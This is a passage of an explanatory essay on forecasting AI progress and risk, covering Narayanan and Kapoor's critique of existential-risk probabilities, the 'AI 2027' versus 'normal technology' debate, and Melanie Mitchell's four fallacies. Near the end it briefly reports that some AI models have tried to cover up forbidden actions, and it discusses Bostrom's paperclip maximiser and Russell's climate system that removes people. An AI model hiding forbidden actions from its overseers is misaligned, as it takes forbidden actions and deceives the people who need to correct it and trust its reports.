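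Comparing reference classes works well as a guide to where people disagree. Someone who thinks extinction is more likely than not will find little support in most of the reference classes, and has to rely on the human example or on an argument about how AI works. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible has to explain why AGI is more like an asteroid than a new species. But the classes don't show who is right, and a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 is too wide to settle much.

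### Should governments act on such numbers?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on probability estimates of AI existential risk. Their 2024 paper, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describes three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. A forecaster can count past cases, as car insurers do, calculate from a trusted model, or offer a personal judgement and point to a good track record.

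Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no event has a single correct reference class and that similarity is a matter of degree. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20 per cent depending on which data an insurer chooses, which is accurate enough for insurance. Finding a suitable class is harder for political events, and harder still for extinction from AI. People have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that we can't tell from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

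Large asteroids are rare too, but astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate from them to big ones, and understand the physics of the damage, whereas no comparable theory exists for AI.

That leaves personal judgement, for which the paper cites the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. AI experts and superforecasters (people with very good records of predicting world events) spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. The experts also disagreed among themselves: a quarter of them said 12 per cent or more, and another quarter said 0.25 per cent or less.

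A good record on other questions would not show which forecaster to believe about AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives an estimate below 1 per cent. That forecaster hugely overstates the risk of one-in-a-million disasters. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell which of the two was better.

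Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor call for policies that help even if the risk is "negligible", a word readers may interpret very differently. Hickman also pointed out that nuclear escalation has no clear reference class, since only one war has involved nuclear weapons, yet governments can hardly ignore it.

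Her main example was Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34 per cent. They raised it to 45 per cent by 28 January and 70 per cent by 11 February, when some commentators were still writing that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. Forecasters can evidently do useful work without an obvious base rate. But countries have invaded each other many times, and in this case forecasters got new evidence from troop movements every week and learned the outcome within months. None of that holds for human extinction, so the example better supports forecasting the warning signs of an AI disaster than estimating the probability of the disaster itself.

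The first reader to comment on the 2024 essay found a different weakness, asking how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk if forecasts about AI are so unreliable. The reader agreed that policies should still help if the risk is tiny, but thought they should also help if it is large. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, because they hold that a state should not do so on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a principle about government, so someone who thinks the state's first duty is to prevent catastrophe could accept everything they say about reference classes and still favour restrictions.

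### Is AI a normal technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and expected its effects to spread gradually. The same month, Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. Many readers saw these as two sides of a dispute over which reference class AI belongs to.

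Some critics reject the comparison with earlier technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't make AI continuous with those technologies. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) calls AI "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet. Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) compares AI to social technology instead, and complains that writers on AGI treat it as a universal solvent for human institutions.

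Narayanan and Kapoor deny that they sorted technologies into normal and abnormal ones. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they describe their thesis as causal, arguing that a more capable model affects society only after companies build products from it, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each step takes time and gives people a chance to intervene. Past technologies illustrate the delays. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century equipment.

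The two sides disagree about which cases to count. Narayanan and Kapoor had examined about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They concluded that adoption in high-stakes work is slow. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that these were the wrong cases. It argued that a hospital has to buy and approve a prediction tool, whereas a doctor can just open a chatbot, and it cited a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a different survey, in which only about 12 per cent of doctors in 2024 had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before. Even estimates of how fast adoption has been so far therefore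 depend on what counts as adoption.

The AI Futures Project used early March 2020 to illustrate the danger of waiting for a good base rate. Some people expected COVID-19 cases to keep growing exponentially, while others noted that the worst scenarios seldom come true. The first group was right. The Project acknowledged that critics could cite scares that came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, and said it only wanted people not to treat deep uncertainty as proof of safety. That modest conclusion is sound, but as evidence that AI in particular is dangerous, COVID-19 is only one more contestable analogy.

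The AI Futures Project sees self-improvement as the main disagreement. In 2025 it expected AI to enter a loop of improving itself within two to ten years. It argued that the slow adoption seen in hospitals and courts would not hold the loop back, because AI companies are skilled users of their own models and face little regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor think the loop would not lead to superintelligence, because a better design can't remove obstacles outside the system, such as the need to learn from the real world. They give the example of self-driving cars, where safety limited how fast developers could gather experience on real roads, and progress took over two decades. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay reflects how inefficiently current AI learns from data, which could change.

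In November 2025 both teams signed a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI is a normal technology until it can do virtually everything the best humans can, and that the world would not be normal at all if such a system were developed and deployed within a decade. Whether AI belongs in the same reference class as electricity therefore depends on what limits its progress, which the comparison was supposed to help determine.

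Disputes about mechanisms can at least produce testable forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because they thought skilled humans were already near the limit. The AI Futures Project saw no reason to put the limit at the human level, and pointed out that human forecasters had improved considerably since the 1980s. Researchers can test the prediction by comparing AI with trained people, without first agreeing whether AI is more like electricity or a new species.

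## Why did Melanie Mitchell say AI is harder than we think, and what has happened since?

*Business Insider* expected ten million self-driving cars on the road by 2020, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million within about a year. Neither prediction came true. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) asked why even experts keep overestimating how close AI is to human ability. She blamed four fallacies, each involving a misleading comparison between machines and people.

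Mitchell, who works at the Santa Fe Institute, was not attacking analogy in general. She began her career studying how a computer program might solve analogy puzzles. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies* (2021), she thinks machines will have to make good analogies before they can approach humanlike intelligence.

### A monkey on its way to the Moon

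People often call an advance on one task a first step towards general AI. They said it of the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the *first-step fallacy*. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. Hubert Dreyfus and Mitchell both thought the missing ingredient was common sense.

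Mitchell's example of GPT-3 turned out to be a poor one. Eevee (2021) shared her paper in a forum post of the same title, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples, which looked like a real step towards generality. ChatGPT, which grew out of the same line of models, appeared nineteen months after the paper. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell told the mathematician Steven Strogatz that she "never would've dreamed" that training on huge amounts of human language and images could take AI so far.

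Strogatz also reminded Mitchell of her 2021 remark that AI systems could not transfer their brilliance to anything they had not trained on. Her example was a program that mastered an Atari game but had to learn it again if someone moved the paddle a few pixels. Mitchell answered that large language models have trained on so much that, in a sense, they don't need to transfer anything, and that she no longer knew how to talk about transfer in a field like mathematics. Transfer is hard to judge because outsiders don't know what is in the training data. This also makes her old claim hard to refute, since any success might reflect something the model had already seen.

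One way round this is to invent problems that are unlikely to be in the data. Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave GPT models puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?", but with the alphabet in a shuffled order or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well on these as on the ordinary puzzles, while the models did much worse. The models tested were GPT-3 and some of its successors, so the result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

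Mitchell now wonders whether AI's success in mathematics resembles that of Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 but led to little outside chess. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Strogatz was talking about one of the latest general-purpose models, which had combined two areas of mathematics to solve a longstanding problem posed by Paul Erdős.

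### Go and charades

The second fallacy Mitchell describes is assuming that tasks are as easy or hard for machines as they are for people. DeepMind's researchers called the board game Go one of "the most challenging of domains" after their program had mastered it. The psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that charades is much harder for a machine than Go, because it takes acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking.

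The roboticist Hans Moravec explained why the assumption fails. Seeing and moving evolved over about a billion years, so people do both without noticing how complicated they are. Deliberate reasoning evolved recently, and people notice the effort it takes.

Ngo applied this argument in the other direction in 2021, writing that if chess and Go were easy for machines, mathematics and physics might be too. Another commenter, Bill Benzon, objected that chess and Go are finite games while mathematics is open-ended. Ngo's guess has held up much better than Benzon's objection. Mitchell said in July 2026 that pure mathematics looks like the height of intelligence to people but may be one of the easier things for a machine.

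In 2021 Mitchell listed making sense of a scene, holding a conversation and walking down a crowded pavement among the hardest things for machines to do. Progress since then has been uneven. Chatbots now converse on almost any subject. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, though they arrived later than predicted in the headlines and run only in areas their operators have chosen.

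Visual perception is still a weak point for AI models. Kelly and colleagues (November 2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped far less with these than with text. Moravec would have expected errors to be concentrated in perception, although the share also depends on how many of the questions involve pictures. The high scores would probably have surprised him, especially as Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

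### "UNDERSTAND" and "G0034"

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about programmers who named the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He called such names *wishful mnemonics*. Programmers who use them assume what they need to show. McDermott suggested that they call the loop "G0034" instead and see whether they could convince anyone that it understood something.

Mitchell found the same habit in modern AI. An IBM executive said that Watson could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds, and a DeepMind researcher described what the Go program AlphaGo "thought" about its chances. Mitchell thought such words mislead the public and even shape how experts think, though scientists may intend them as shorthand. Ngo agreed, and gave "planning" as another example. Many AI programs plan by searching through a tree of possible moves, which is very different from how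 a person plans.

The names of tests can mislead too. By 2021 machines had outscored people on a "reading comprehension" test, and news outlets ran headlines saying that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But a program can learn a shortcut, a statistical pattern that gives the right answer without the skill the test is named for. Mitchell later described a network that was very good at telling malignant skin lesions from harmless ones, partly because photographs of malignant lesions more often had a ruler in them.

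A score can overstate a model's ability if the model takes shortcuts, but also if it answers inconsistently. When Kelly and colleagues required models to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average for the best five fell to 86 per cent. A user who relies on the model every day will notice this inconsistency, which isn't apparent from a name like "visual reasoning".

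The LessWrong post *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"* agreed that loose language misleads journalists but doubted that it does much harm among researchers, who can usually translate "AlphaGo's goal" into a statement about what the program's training rewards. The reviewer made an exception for AI safety, where treating a system as a person can hide the hard part of a problem.

### Is intelligence all in the brain?

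The last fallacy is the assumption that intelligence happens entirely in the brain, so a computer with enough processing power and the right software could match a person. One example is Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10¹⁵ calculations per second would more likely than not be enough. Mitchell commented, "No body needed!" She cited research on *embodied cognition*, the theory that thinking depends on perception, action and emotion. The evidence includes extensive links between the brain's systems for thought and those for sensing and moving, and the use of physical metaphors for abstract ideas in everyday language.

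Such findings describe how people think but don't show that every intelligent system must work the same way. Ngo thought the theory was too vague to rule much out, since some AI systems already combined images with text and others perceived and acted in simulated worlds. The LessWrong reviewer supposed that using the body might multiply the brain's computing power by as much as 100 and argued that developers could compensate by building bigger computers.

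A reader of that review offered a better reason to care about bodies, which is that they let a learner run experiments. A child who pushes a block and then pushes it differently can compare two cases in which only the push has changed, and so learns what causes what. Thousands of hours of video would not give such clean comparisons. On this account, a simulation or a remotely controlled robot might do just as well as a body.

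Mitchell has moved towards this position. In the interview *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (Riley, 2026), she called herself "agnostic" on whether intelligence needs a body, but was sure that a body makes learning more efficient. Ten weeks later, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, she still gave the lack of a body as one of the main reasons language models differ from people.

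Language models can now control bodies they were not trained in. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose models a simulated humanoid and ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. This result is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that useful knowledge of the physical world comes only from having a body. It is consistent with the weaker claim that having a body makes learning more efficient, because the models needed far more text than any child hears.

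### Can a superintelligence want only paperclips?

Mitchell also argued that two well-known warnings about AI commit the fourth fallacy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that intelligence and goals are *orthogonal*, meaning that "any level of intelligence could be combined with any final goal". He imagines a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which uses up the Earth's resources doing so. Stuart Russell, who had debated Mitchell on existential risk in February 2021, imagines a climate-control system that restores carbon dioxide to its old level by getting rid of people.

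Mitchell thought both men were imagining a machine that surpasses people while lacking basic common sense. She wrote that human intelligence is closely tied to emotions, desires, a sense of self and everyday knowledge of the world, and that it is not clear anyone could separate them.

But Bostrom's claim is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and facts about human minds can't rule out other kinds of minds. The LessWrong reviewer gave the example of a chess program that uses plenty of computing power to pursue a silly goal, protecting its pawns instead of its king. The argument also doesn't require the system to lack common sense. Russell's climate system could know that its makers would be horrified and go ahead anyway, because knowing what people want doesn't make a system want it too.

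A chess program is narrow, however, and Mitchell was writing about general intelligence. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), the report of a workshop where she presented the fallacies, warns against assuming that human traits are just quirks, since any generally intelligent system might need them to some degree. If so, a system entirely without those traits could not be generally intelligent. Nobody has shown that this is true, and even if it is, it might not make AI safe. Ngo pointed out that sociopaths have emotions, a sense of self and common sense, but nobody would want them to have superhuman intelligence.

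Mitchell's objection works better against the claim that such a machine is *likely*. Developers train their models on human writing, which would be a strange way to produce a mind that cares only about paperclips. The reviewer suggested that she might have meant something like this. Models trained this way do have a good deal of everyday knowledge, but common sense has evidently not been enough to make AI systems do as they are told. Lindsey reports that some of these models have tried to cover up forbidden actions.

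### Springs, winters and alchemists

Mitchell expected the disappointments to continue because AI has repeatedly gone through "springs" of optimism and investment, followed by "winters" in which funding and jobs became scarce.

| Spring | Source of optimism | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s to early 1970s | The perceptron (an early neural network) and programs that reasoned with symbols | Very negative reports to the British and American governments, then a winter |
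| Early to late 1980s | Expert systems, which followed rules written by human specialists, and large government projects | The systems failed in unfamiliar situations, and a winter began |
| From about 2010 | Neural networks with many layers, trained on large amounts of data | No winter by December 2026 |

In 1984 McDermott warned that funding might collapse within five years if self-driving vehicles failed to appear, and an AI winter began about five years later. By the time Mitchell received her doctorate in 1990, people were advising her to leave the words "artificial intelligence" out of her job applications.

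This reference class contains only two cases, the two AI springs that had already ended, both in winters. A forecaster who began by treating every rate of failure as equally likely would put the chance of a third winter at 75 per cent, but that estimate assumes the same process is still at work. Mitchell told Riley that the American military paid for most AI research in earlier decades, and that companies made little money from AI until recently. Private investors and paying customers can also lose confidence, but not necessarily for the reasons that led governments to cut their budgets.

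She also cites a longer record of failed forecasts. In 1960 Herbert Simon expected machines to do any human work within twenty years, and in 1961 Claude Shannon expected something like a science-fiction robot within ten or fifteen. These examples show that eminent people can be badly wrong about AI, but they don't give a base rate, because Mitchell picked well-known failures instead of collecting every forecast. Also, until human-level AI exists, every forecast that it will arrive by a given date fails when that date passes, so the record would look much the same whether such AI was two years away or a hundred.

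Mitchell also uses analogies. One is the monkey on its way to the Moon, but a reader could just as easily choose the Wright brothers' first flight, which lasted seconds and was a step towards the Moon. She also likens AI to alchemy, following the AI researcher Terry Winograd, who wrote in 1977 that his colleagues were mixing things together to see what happened. Winograd added that the alchemists' experience had supplied the data for chemistry, so the comparison is less gloomy than it sounds. It also fails in an important way, because AI developers have made working systems without a theory of why they work, whereas the alchemists never made gold.

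### What she predicted

The paper's clearest forecast is that the cycle of springs and winters "is likely to continue". Mitchell gave no date, so the absence of a winter since 2021 doesn't refute her, although the current spring has lasted about as long as the first. Lukeprog, a commenter on Eevee's post, wished sceptics like her would make numerical forecasts, because he couldn't tell whether she expected human-level AI sooner or later than the people who had made them. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, recalled that she sometimes spoke of a century or more.

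Mitchell spends most of the paper warning against inferences that are still bad despite rapid progress in AI. For example, winning at Go still doesn't imply skill at charades. But nearly all her warnings are about reasons for expecting AI too soon. They offered little protection against expecting it too late, and her surprise at what came next suggests that she made that mistake.

The optimistic forecasts she listed included one from 2008 by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. By his own account, it has not quite done so. *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026) reports that he now puts the chance of a minimal form of AGI before 2028 at over 50 per cent, with 65 per cent as a provisional figure. If he is right this time, and means roughly what he meant in 2008, his earlier forecast will have been off by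 two or three years, almost twenty years ahead. The surveys of AI researchers that Mitchell cited gave a median date between 2040 and 2060.

In 2016 the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Mitchell wrote in The Yale Review that ten years later, AI had not replaced any radiologists and there was a serious shortage of them. She thinks forecasters go wrong by treating a job as a list of separate tasks, when most jobs also require people to connect the tasks and adapt when something changes.

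### A better vocabulary

Mitchell ends her paper by calling for better words for what machines can do and for a science of intelligence that draws on the study of children and animals. She has since written a lot about the language used to describe AI, including *The metaphors of artificial intelligence*, a 2024 column for *Science*. In her Yale Review essay, she describes the name "artificial intelligence" as a kind of original sin. Simon and Allen Newell had preferred "complex information processing", which would not have led people to think of a program as a person.

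She thinks the choice of metaphor has practical effects. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has defended training AI on copyrighted books by comparing it to a person learning from textbooks. The defence would make little sense if people thought of a chatbot as a library. Mitchell also objects to calling AI systems "devious" or "scheming", and told Riley that politicians were making policy based on such language. Yet her own July 2025 *Science* column was titled *Why AI chatbots lie to us*.

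Some scholars prefer to call AI a cultural technology, like writing or the printing press. Farrell and Shalizi, for example, compare it to social technology. Mitchell presents this view sympathetically. The comparison discourages people from giving chatbots IQ tests, but it leaves out abilities that matter for forecasting risk, such as writing software and solving open problems in mathematics, which a library can't do.

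The scientific half of her remedy is easier to put into practice. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell recalls Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reading people's expressions. The horse failed if he couldn't see the questioner's face, or if the questioner didn't know the answer. Mitchell wants AI researchers to run similar control experiments, vary their test questions and study failures.

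Her own group did this with puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. They asked OpenAI's o3, two other models and a group of people to state the rule as well as produce the grid. When people got the grid right, they gave the intended rule about 90 per cent of the time. The models did so about 70 per cent of the time, and otherwise gave a wrong rule or one that fitted the examples but wasn't what the puzzle's designers had intended.
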